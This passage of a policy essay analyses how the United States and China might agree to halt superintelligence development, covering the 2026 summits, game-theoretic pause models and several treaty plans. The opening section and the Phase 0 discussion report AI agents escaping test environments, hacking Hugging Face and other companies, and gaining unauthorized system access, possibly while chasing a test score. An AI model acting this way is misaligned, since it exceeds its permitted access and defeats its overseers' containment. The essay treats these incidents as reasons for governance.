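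### The July 2026 break-in as a warning shot

Plan A predicts that alarming events will do much to persuade governments, and one occurred the month it was published. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents targeted cybersecurity data sets rather than money, which puzzled the victims. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo guesses that the agents were only pursuing a high score on the test. He expects later systems, with goals such as annual profit or victory in a war, to fail on a larger scale.

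People who accept every fact about the break-in can still disagree about what to do. Kokotajlo says some see no real problem, while others would spend more on safety without slowing down. A third group would slow down by a few months and still beat China, whose companies he puts about six months behind. He thinks a few months won't be enough. Of these views, only his gives much reason to seek a deal with Beijing.

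A frightening incident can also strengthen the case for racing, because an AI that can break into companies is valuable as a weapon. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. In the previous section's formulas, such incidents can raise both *W*, the value of winning, and *q*, the risk of disaster, so the threshold at which the game changes may rise as fast as the risk. Beijing can also easily dismiss this incident, because the agents belonged to an American company.

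Since July, AI companies and their staff have moved further toward restraint than either government. A thousand employees signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate any slowdown with other governments. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that in September Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic and Sam Altman scaled back development at OpenAI. That month, President Donald Trump told reporters "Whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow.

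In a reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks that trying it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to shut development down. Governments would then come to want a halt after signing a weaker deal, so they would need other reasons to sign that first deal.

### The summits of September and November 2026

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September. Chinese state media had described the preparatory talks as "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a channel through which each government could tell the other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"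 dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, which the two sides had agreed to use, so the name does not show that either government expects machines that exceed all humans.

Xi said at the summit that AI must always remain under human control. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews, reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Trump's statement is more informative, because almost any government would say what Xi said, whichever game it was playing. Wanting to preserve the lead is what one would expect from a leader who ranks T above C, or even R above C. But a president in an assurance game who distrusted China would also want to protect the lead, so the statement is weaker evidence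 than it looks.

On 10 November, Bessent set out the American aims for the next round in a speech in New York, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries would go on competing, but would share methods for testing advanced models and set up the direct channel for alerts. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called for making cooperation the main theme and managing differences properly, but the specific AI proposals came from Bessent, as reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) by 凤凰网, the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

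The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without one. The agreement limits how armed forces use AI but leaves both countries free to build whatever they like. It also requires little sacrifice, because keeping a human involved slows military decisions somewhat but would not make any government expect to lose the race to superintelligence. Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

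In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, and this measure did affect the race. Bessent added that China was probably many years behind, and that it had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could still buy under licence because it was building its own supply. If he is right, China is accepting slower progress now in return for independence, which fits Friedman's account of a government that values control over its own technology. Chinese buyers may also doubt that American chips will stay available.

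Bessent's estimate counts against the view that Washington is in an assurance game. A government that preferred mutual restraint and believed its rival was many years behind could slow down at little risk, but the administration told its laboratories to keep their lead. However, China may be years behind in chips while its models trail by only about six months, as Kokotajlo estimates, and a six-month lead would not survive a long pause.

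### Opposing readings of the talks

Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Before the summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries weren't ready to slow down but had plenty to talk about. If these readings are right, the dialogue is a way to make the race less dangerous, and governments in a prisoner's dilemma would also want such a dialogue.

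Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but told the Associated Press that to succeed, Trump and Xi needed only to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the new working groups even though the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The MIRI draft has a staged version that starts with confidence-building and transparency, and the incident channel could count as a first step in it. Friedman also supports hotlines and reciprocal notifications, but as part of gradual arms control in which a global bargain is at most a distant endpoint. The channel could therefore be the start of a halt, a substitute for one, or neither.

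The exchange over Amodei's September essay shows how hard it is to interpret a refusal. Amodei called for a slowdown and said that pacing AI development globally would require cooperation with China, but also wanted the United States to keep its chip restrictions and slow China's progress. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Beijing was rejecting a package in which it would slow down while behind and remain behind. Its answer is weak evidence of how it would respond to equal limits. At a defence conference in Beijing that week, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because they increasingly needed to cooperate.

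### Voters

Many people outside government want a halt. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories don't control a government, and because they chose to sign, they aren't a representative sample of the public.

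Electoral pressure could change a government's payoffs even if its leaders never come to fear superintelligence. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which a government's payoff is 5 if it races while its rival halts, 4 if both halt, 2 if both race and 0 if it halts while its rival races. Suppose that lost support lowers the governing party's payoff from racing by 1.5 points, whatever the rival does. The payoff from racing alone falls to 3.5 and from mutual racing to 0.5. Mutual restraint is now the best outcome, and the government does better by halting if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to halt. But this works only where voters can punish leaders. If it changed Washington's payoffs and left Beijing in a prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone would still not sustain a deal.

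In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations describes AI as already deeply unpopular and predicts that it will be the most important issue of the 2028 election. But McGuire also notes that AI does not appear in Gallup's latest poll of the issues that matter most to Americans. Until Americans' dislike of AI affects how they vote, politicians risk little by racing to develop it.

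Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that only two potential presidential candidates, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, had supported even a pause on building data centres, and to varying degrees. The progressive pollster Adam Carlson called this a strategic error and wondered whether the Republican vice president, JD Vance, might back a moratorium first. Such a moratorium would respond to what Axios calls a voter rebellion over data centres, but voters who don't want a data centre nearby may have no view on a treaty with China and might be content for companies to build it elsewhere.

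### What would reveal an assurance preference

Observers can't tell from racing whether a state is in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because states may race in both, and they can learn little from talks. Signing a strict treaty is also ambiguous, because a state in a prisoner's dilemma would accept a deal that effectively bound both sides. The remaining test is whether a state keeps to the halt when its rival has stopped and it could gain an advantage by cheating.

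| What a government does | Prefers a race to any halt (deadlock) | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to talks, an incident channel or shared testing methods | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Races while its rival races | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Accepts a binding cap, with foreign inspectors and penalties | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Holds back after confirming that its rival has stopped, when it could cheat unpunished | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |

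Everything the two governments agreed in September and November belongs in the first row. Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should move a belief, gives a sense of how weak that evidence is. Suppose an analyst is sure that Beijing is in one of the last two columns and gives a 30% chance to the assurance game. If a government would agree to an incident channel 95% of the time in an assurance game and 85% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, news of the channel raises the analyst's estimate from 30% to about 32%. If the behaviour in the last row had a 60% chance in an assurance game and a 5% chance in a prisoner's dilemma, seeing it would raise the estimate from 30% to about 84%. The percentages are illustrative, but any plausible ones will give a similar contrast.

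Nobody can observe the last row until one side has stopped, which makes it a dangerous test. The third row is easier to test, and a failure there would be informative, because a government that refused a fair and well-policed cap would probably refuse a looser one. Some of Friedman's proposals would test it on a small scale. Beijing could admit inspectors to a few declared civilian data centres, and Washington could relax some chip controls in return. Each would give up something it values, which neither had to do for the incident channel.

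## One country goes first

A government that halts before its rivals have agreed to anything takes a risk to find out whether they want a halt too. Two of the four plans begin this way. Under ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, each country first bans superintelligence in its own law, and international institutions follow. Under Aguirre's plan, the United States pauses its largest training runs and warns that it may restart them.

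### A Narrow Path

The plan in *A Narrow Path* grew out of two proposals from 2023. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a joint laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a global cap on training compute, one of many proposals that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews. Both proposals begin with an agreement between states. *A Narrow Path* keeps the compute limits and the joint laboratory but puts national bans before them.

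Miotti, who founded ControlAI, explains the plan's three phases in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Phase 0 aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years while other AI development continues. *A Narrow Path* estimates that, without intervention, superintelligence would arrive within three to 15 years of 2024. Miotti calls the 20-year figure a "forcing function" because it makes policymakers ask whether their measures would hold for that long, rather than settle for ones that help a little. He also doubts that governments could build the institutions and the science much faster.

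The first of Phase 0's four conditions is that no AI may improve other AIs, since a system that can design its successors can get around every other limit. The rule applies only to what Miotti calls "found systems", which developers grow through mathematical optimization instead of writing by hand. This spares ordinary software but covers every large language model. Engineers could still use AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development, and chip designers could still use it in their work. Using GPT-4 to contribute considerably to GPT-5 would be a violation, and courts would settle the cases in between. Miotti conceded that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their models to speed up their engineers, and the practice has spread since. If only one country enforced this condition, its companies would lose a tool that their foreign competitors use every day.

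The second condition is that no AI may be able to break out of its environment. Miotti's example is OpenAI's o1, which in a 2024 security test found that the challenge was broken, gained access to the system running it, and solved the challenge there. o1 escaped one layer of containment, and much worse incidents have happened since, including the Hugging Face break-in. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, and Google has revealed that Gemini hacked three companies in May. Under the plan, developers would have to remove or contain this ability, or withdraw the model. If the rule were enforced today, it could halt the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

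The third condition rules out "unbounded" AIs, systems whose developers can't say in advance what they will and won't be able to do. AlphaFold passes easily because it only predicts protein structures. A general model could pass if its developer showed, for instance, that nothing in its training data could have taught it chemistry.

The fourth condition limits how generally intelligent a system may become by requiring licences for models above a compute threshold. Miotti regards compute as only a proxy for intelligence, and so adds a second trigger. Regulators would give AIs and human remote workers the same tasks, and any system that outperformed the workers would be treated as above the threshold, however little compute it used.

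Phase 1 aims for stability. An International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would track stocks of compute and check that each country enforces the conditions. Countries would also monitor one another and sanction violators. A cap on the total computing power of each data centre would set a minimum breakout time, because a violator would first have to smuggle in more chips and then wait years for the training run to finish. The approach could fail if a violator trained one model across many small sites, but Miotti argues that slow connections make this inefficient for now.

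The incentive to join is GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, a joint laboratory with military-grade security that could do riskier research than private companies. Members would share the results once GUARD had shown them to be safe. The interviewer asked what a country like Nigeria would receive, given that most of the discoveries could also serve as weapons. Miotti conceded that some results might go only to governments, through special channels. A small state would therefore give up its freedom to develop AGI now in return for benefits that others could later withhold.

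Miotti points to the IAEA and the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that such institutions can work. The convention is a poor precedent for a halt that depends on verification, because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years after signing it.

Phase 2 would aim for what Miotti calls flourishing. Scientists would develop a way to measure intelligence, as earlier scientists did for temperature, and use it to build transformative AI that remains a tool under human control. The plan would still not aim for superintelligence.

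The order of the phases creates the strategic problem. Phase 0 relies on an international treaty as well as national law, but the commission, the sanctions and GUARD come only in Phase 1. Until then, a country that follows the plan can appeal to the treaty if its rivals have signed it, but it has no international inspectorate to check on them and few ways to make them comply.

### The campaign for national bans

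ControlAI has since built a campaign around the national part of Phase 0. Under *The Direct Institutional Plan*, the group designs policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then briefs everyone involved in the democratic process, from legislators to journalists, and tries to persuade them to take a position. An essay partly reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Designing the DIP* contrasts this with the work of organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour. ControlAI argues that even a perfect test changes nothing if nobody is obliged to act on it.

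ControlAI (2026) reports that its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 offices in the US Congress by March 2026. More than 110 British lawmakers had recognized superintelligence as a national security threat, and the House of Lords had debated it twice. The group then began to press harder for a prohibition, as it explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

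In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 next year to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

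Later that month, US Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The campaign has so far won signatures and debates but no laws. Even a British ban would remove only a minor competitor. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent could move the work abroad. An American ban would matter far more because it would stop the leader. But if that ban were permanent, China would have no reason to follow, since the United States would not resume development whatever China did.

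### Aguirre's gate closure

Aguirre deals with this by making the American halt conditional. His *Appendixes* describe an example in four steps.

1. The US executive branch, citing national security, asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request goes to companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. Washington urges other countries to take similar steps and indicates that it may lift the pause if they refuse.
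2. Within about a year, American regulators require developers to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Chipmakers must add controls to their hardware, so that a tightly connected cluster faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second needs regular permission from a remote "governor" to go on computing.
3. The United States, China and any other country that can make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the IAEA. Members restrict exports of advanced chips to non-members and can get technical help in managing their own AI.
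4. The hardware reports its usage directly to the agency. The agency and its members agree limits on compute, which then have the force of law in each member state.

The governor threshold is about 1,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster just below it would take about 32 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, while one with 100,000 H100-equivalents would take less than four months. Regulators could therefore ignore nearly every computer in the world. *Keep the Future Human* also argues that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to allow global limits without intrusive surveillance.

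Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a pause request to users of chips "manufactured in the US" would miss most foreign developers unless officials read it to include American designs. The cap also restrains China less than the US. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a Chinese developer starting from that scale could increase its training compute 250-fold before reaching the cap, though newer Chinese models are presumably closer to it. Beijing could keep to the cap and still use the pause to catch up, so its acceptance would reveal little about its preferences until Chinese companies came near the limit.

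### How much time a lone halt buys

A halt by the leading country alone can delay superintelligence but cannot prevent it. If the rival advances at the same speed, the delay roughly equals the leader's lead. In 2025, MIRI estimated the American lead over China at about six months. Kokotajlo gave the same figure in the summer of 2026. If both were right, China kept pace in the year between, despite having fewer and worse chips.

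If one country halts alone, the model gap determines how soon its rival catches up, and the chip gap affects how fast the rival moves after that. Suppose the United States stops when China is six months behind, measured at the American pace. The time China takes to catch up then depends on its own pace.

| China's pace, compared with the American pace before the halt | Delay if the United States was one year from superintelligence | Delay if it was two years away |
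|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6 months | 6 months |
| Three quarters | 12 months | 16 months |
| Half | 24 months | 36 months |

If the United States paused, China might well slow down too. A follower can train on the leader's output and copy methods that already work, but it loses both advantages once it catches up. Chip controls would slow China further, which is a reason for the United States to keep them during a pause. But Beijing has already rejected a package in which America slows down and China stays short of chips, in its reaction to Amodei's September essay. Keeping the controls could therefore give the United States more time to negotiate but make a deal harder to reach.

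Instead of pausing, the leading country could keep racing and use its lead to work on safety. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a supporter of a global treaty objects that beating China this way leaves only "a couple months" to solve the safety problems. The few extra months gained by halting alone would also be too few if the work takes years, so most of the value of going first has to come from its effect on the rival.

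### When a pause reassures a rival

If the leading country visibly stops first, its rival no longer has to guess whether it will. The rival then stops too if it is in an assurance game, where it prefers to stop as long as the other side does. It exploits the pause if it is in a prisoner's dilemma, where it prefers to continue whatever the other side does, or if it is behind and sees a chance to overtake.

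That reasoning assumes that the rival believes in the pause. Beijing would also have to consider whether Washington was trying to trick it into stopping. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, analyses how states overcome this kind of suspicion. A costly signal reassures when a state that meant to exploit the other side would be unwilling to send it. Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War are the standard example. The Soviet Union agreed in a 1987 treaty to destroy about twice as many missiles as the United States, and a year later announced that it would cut its forces by half a million troops.

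A short pause fails Kydd's test. Let *q* be the chance that the rival responds by stopping, and let V be the leader's payoff if the rival doesn't and the leader restarts with a smaller lead. Pausing is then better than racing when

*q*C + (1 − *q*)V > R

which gives

*q* > (R − V) / (C − V)

Suppose the leader's payoff is 4 if it pauses and the rival follows (C), 1.5 if it pauses and the rival doesn't (V), and 2 if it doesn't pause (R). A sincere leader should then pause if it sees more than a 20% chance that the rival will follow. A leader that plans to cheat once the rival has stopped expects 5 (T) instead of 4, so it needs only a 14% chance and is more willing to announce a pause.

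A pause can distinguish a sincere government from an ambitious one if the ambitious one has more to lose by giving up its lead. Suppose the ambitious government expects to win the race, so racing is worth 3 to it instead of 2. It will then pause only if the chance of Beijing following is above 43%, while the sincere government's threshold stays at 20%. If the chance is about 30%, only the sincere government pauses, so Beijing can take a pause as evidence of sincerity. Inspections have a similar effect because they make secret cheating harder and so reduce the expected gain from it.

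*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the closely related problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use overwhelmingly powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper leaves aside promises not to build such AI, but its categories of costly signal also apply to a halt, and the examples in the table are adapted from them.

| Type of signal | When the state pays | Example in a halt | Would a state that plans to cheat send it? |
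|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Months of cancelled training runs | Yes, if it expects to win more later |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Yearly payments for an inspectorate | Yes, for the same reason |
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public pledge to voters and allies | Yes, if victory would outweigh the disgrace |
| Reducible cost | At once, with repayment if it keeps its word | Assets held by a third party | Less likely, if the sum is large enough |
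| Foreclosure guarantee | It removes the option | Chips that cannot run training above the cap | No, if the rival can verify it |

Patell and Guest doubt that sunk costs can reassure rivals when the potential gain is this large. An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from keeping its rivals calm until it is ready, so it will accept any sunk cost that a peaceful state would. Reassurance is somewhat easier with a halt than in the case they consider, because cancelling training runs also delays the advantage the aggressive state wants.

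They also identify two problems that grow with the power of AI. The first is that a loss that looks heavy today may look trivial to a state that has since gained overwhelming strength. The second is that intentions change when governments change. Aguirre's plan is vulnerable to the second problem because its first step is an act of the executive branch. His *Appendixes* mention that a 2023 American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the government has since rescinded it. Beijing has therefore seen an American president cancel a predecessor's AI rules, and would have reason to doubt that a pause resting on the same authority would last.

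Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain. A state that doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States will get one, needs less reassurance, and needs it only until the strategic situation changes. By that reasoning, the pause in Aguirre's plan would have to keep Beijing's confidence until inspectors and hardware controls could take over. But American hardware controls alone would take about a year, and the treaty comes after them. With a six-month lead, Washington might have to decide whether to lift the pause before it could check what China was doing.

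### The threat to resume

Warning that the pause may end greatly reduces what the United States would lose if China did not follow. If the United States could not restart, a failed pause would leave it with S = 0, and a sincere leader would need to believe there was a 50% chance of China following, instead of 20%, to justify pausing.

The US threat to resume is believable as long as the United States would rather race than hold back alone. It would prefer to hold back alone only if racing looked so dangerous that stopping was best whatever China did, as in the last row of the table based on Gan's formulas. Political pressure also makes the threat more believable, since companies with idle chips and unpaid investors would push to restart. However, the argument for the pause can weaken the threat, because a president who had told the country that training above 10²⁷ FLOP might kill everyone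 would find it awkward to resume in response to China's refusal to stop.

A believable threat to resume development can still undo the reassurance. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only when it comes with an assurance that the other side can avoid the punishment by complying. To make its threat believable, the United States would keep its clusters powered, its researchers employed and its next training run planned. A state preparing to break out of the halt would do the same, so Chinese officials would have to decide whether the preparations were insurance or part of a plan to cheat.

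In 1985 the Soviet Union began a conditional pause in nuclear testing and invited the United States to join. American officials suspected that Moscow had hurried through its tests beforehand and was giving up little. The United States went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. An American pause at 10²⁷ FLOP could meet the same response if it came just after the leading companies had finished a generation of large training runs.

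Aguirre's example doesn't specify how long the United States would wait or what would count as a refusal. That vagueness gives Washington freedom but makes the pause less reassuring. Washington could commit to restarting only on evidence it had specified in advance, such as a foreign training run above the cap, and could give Chinese observers access to its idle clusters before asking for access to China's. It would still be able to restart, but an unprovoked restart would be easier to detect and harder to justify.

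### Enforcing a ban inside China

Even if the American pause persuaded Beijing, China would still have to enforce a pause of its own. In 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, invited participants to look for weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. One participant examined how Phase 0 would work inside China's political system and found four assumptions that don't fit it.

The first is that regulators can be independent of politicians. Under the plan, they could shut down a training run, revoke licences, prosecute individuals, and dissolve a company and auction its assets. In China, the participant argues, regulators face pressure from the central government, local officials and business, and often enforce rules in bursts that follow the Party's priorities. A regulator under such pressure might begin by overlooking minor underreporting and end up hiding a project. The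 participant suggests asking for competence and transparency rather than independence, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies within Party-led ministries.

The second assumption is that local governments will obey Beijing. Local leaders advance by delivering growth and prestige, and a successful AI laboratory brings both. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in the provinces of Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. They stopped only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. AI has similar regional champions, such as the speech-recognition company iFlytek in Anhui. The participant recommends offering local officials equipment, training and standard protocols, presented as capacity-building, which would also let the international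 body observe them. More central control might also help, but the participant is unsure because it conflicts with the ideal of independent regulators.

Third, companies may evade the rules even if officials are honest. A laboratory could train several models, each below the licensing threshold, on grey-market chips, pass an audit, and then merge them into a far more capable one. Aguirre's accounting rule would count all that compute towards the cap, but inspectors would still have to find it. The participant's main example of weak internal oversight is the retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited flaws in Android to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps. Proposed remedies include logging snapshots of a model during training, building security into chips, and using the Party committees already inside technology companies to enforce compliance.

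These problems also exist in the United States, where regulators face lobbying and states compete for data centres. The participant thinks that the United States and its leading laboratories may currently be the bigger obstacle to an agreement, and that China's central control could even help once Beijing had decided to comply.

The fourth problem is that China's reasons for complying may weaken as it learns to make its own advanced chips. The participant expects this to be the biggest obstacle to an ambitious treaty. In the earlier example, a sanction lowered T from 5 to 3, below the 4 that each state gets from mutual restraint. If China no longer needed foreign chips and the same sanction lowered T only to 4.5, China would again do better by cheating. Bessent's account of China ordering few American chips while it builds its own supply suggests that China's dependence on foreign chips has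 begun to decline.

*A Narrow Path* leaves defection by states to Phase 1. The participant would deal with it from the start, with sanctions for states that cheat or stay out. States that join would get access to markets and advanced chips, and could use the best models that have passed safety tests. China would get a senior role in GUARD if it joined. Members would also promise early on to share some of the profits if any of them built a safe AGI. Most of these offers need other countries' consent, so a country that goes first can promise them but can't deliver them alone.

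## A two-power treaty extended to the world

A country that halts alone has to worry that its rival will keep going. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, the United States and China would avoid this problem by stopping together, under rules that each can check, and would then bring in everyone else. Even if the two reassure each other, they still have to deal with some 190 other governments, many of which may not share their fear of superintelligence or may see a chance to get ahead.

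### What the two powers would sign

A developer planning a training run between the draft's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and its cap of 10²⁴ would have to submit its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data and use only techniques on an approved list. The run could begin only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, had approved it in writing. The rule would apply in every member state, so a French laboratory would need both American and Chinese approval to train even a modest model in this range.

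People could keep using existing models, including those trained far above the cap, but could not improve them much, because the draft limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP. Many of these models are already public, so governments can't stop people from running them, but governments can stop large modifications, which take many chips. The agreement's technical staff could exempt particular uses, such as medicine and self-driving cars, from the cap.

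Members would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and put it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. An appendix to the same report allows two years for the smallest clusters, which looks more realistic. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the two powers could limit how many the world makes each year, so that no member stockpiles them before leaving the treaty.

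Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but include them because better training methods weaken a compute cap, sometimes suddenly. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold, a gain that would ordinarily take nearly two years. The draft restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose systems, on training across scattered sites, and on better designs and manufacturing methods for AI chips. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would still be allowed. One precedent is American nuclear secrecy law, which since 1946 has restricted some information from the moment anyone produces it.

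These rules can be enforced only if there are few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, including a critical core of probably hundreds. Governments would interview such people, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues wrote that once models could automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control what people use them for, which is far more intrusive. Laboratories now use their models throughout their research, so a halt signed today would probably need those controls from the start.

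### Two votes or fifteen

An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The two drafts set the same limits on training and cluster size and use almost the same wording for the rules on force, but they differ in who decides.

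| | Draft published with the book | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones | The United States and China, who may admit others |
| Voting | Mostly by majority | Both must agree |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run, and 30 days' silence counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
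| Short-notice inspection of a suspected site | A majority of the council can order one | Both powers must agree |
| Information on declared training runs | An international agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation | The United States and China receive all of it |
| Amendments | Any member can block one | The two powers decide |

Under the book's version, eight states could order an inspection of an American data centre over Washington's objection. Great powers have seldom accepted such a power over them. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority whose punishments no state could veto. The later draft gives both powers a veto, which makes it easier for them to sign but also lets each block a search of a suspected site on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect each government's intelligence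 services to make up for this, which may or may not be enough to find a hidden site.

The later draft gives other countries a worse bargain. They would have no vote, and the two powers could change the terms without them. A Dutch company could sell chipmaking machines to a South Korean one only if both Washington and Beijing agreed. Scher and colleagues accept that states with large economies or armies will join only if it serves their interests. They leave seats on the council open to negotiation, but each new seat adds a veto.

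### Six stages and what each one costs

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign all this at once. An appendix sketches six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. They don't discuss which steps a state could undo, so the table's last column is an inference from their terms.

| Stage | What the United States and China do | What they could not take back |
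|---|---|---|
| 1. First transparency | Promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; track chips and make limited declarations | Very little |
| 2. Regular disclosure | Open secure channels; report each year, in confidence, on major AI systems and on the location and size of data centres; give notice of large training runs | Secrets |
| 3. Negotiated limits | Negotiate the cap and the research rules; test ways of checking what chips are doing | Details of how their facilities work |
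| 4. Full agreement | Stop training above the cap; put chips under monitoring; restrict research | Time, research teams and the right to leave with their chips |
| 5. Work on safety | Study how to build superintelligence safely while the limits hold | More time |
| 6. Superintelligence | Build it under joint safeguards | The option of not having built it |

Either government could drop its stage-one promises the next day. Stage two brings the first permanent loss, because a rival cannot forget where a data centre is. Declaring big commercial sites would reveal little, since Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably already find clusters of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. China might lose more than the United States from declaring its sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and an honest declaration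 could expose how they did it. The United States, as the leader, would lose in a different way, because describing what its best systems can do also shows a follower which lines of work are worth pursuing.

The heavy losses come in stage four. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead. American companies would still have the better models for a while, but they would break up the teams and sell or convert the clusters that could have produced the next ones. China's loss is less obvious. It would have to stop improving the domestic chips that it hopes will free it from foreign suppliers, because the research limits cover chips. A freeze would therefore leave China close behind in models and far behind in hardware, and each government could think the other had got the better deal.

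Stage four also restricts withdrawal. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, so the rules prevent it from returning to where it started. Scher and colleagues want exit to be hard because one departure could restart the race. But the rule also makes joining harder, because a government that cannot easily leave needs more confidence in its partner before it joins.

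Under this scheme, the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September belongs to stage two, and their November understanding about humans in military decisions resembles a stage-one promise. The public accounts of the summits don't mention any declaration of chips or data centres, the first step with permanent drawbacks.

### Why two countries are not enough

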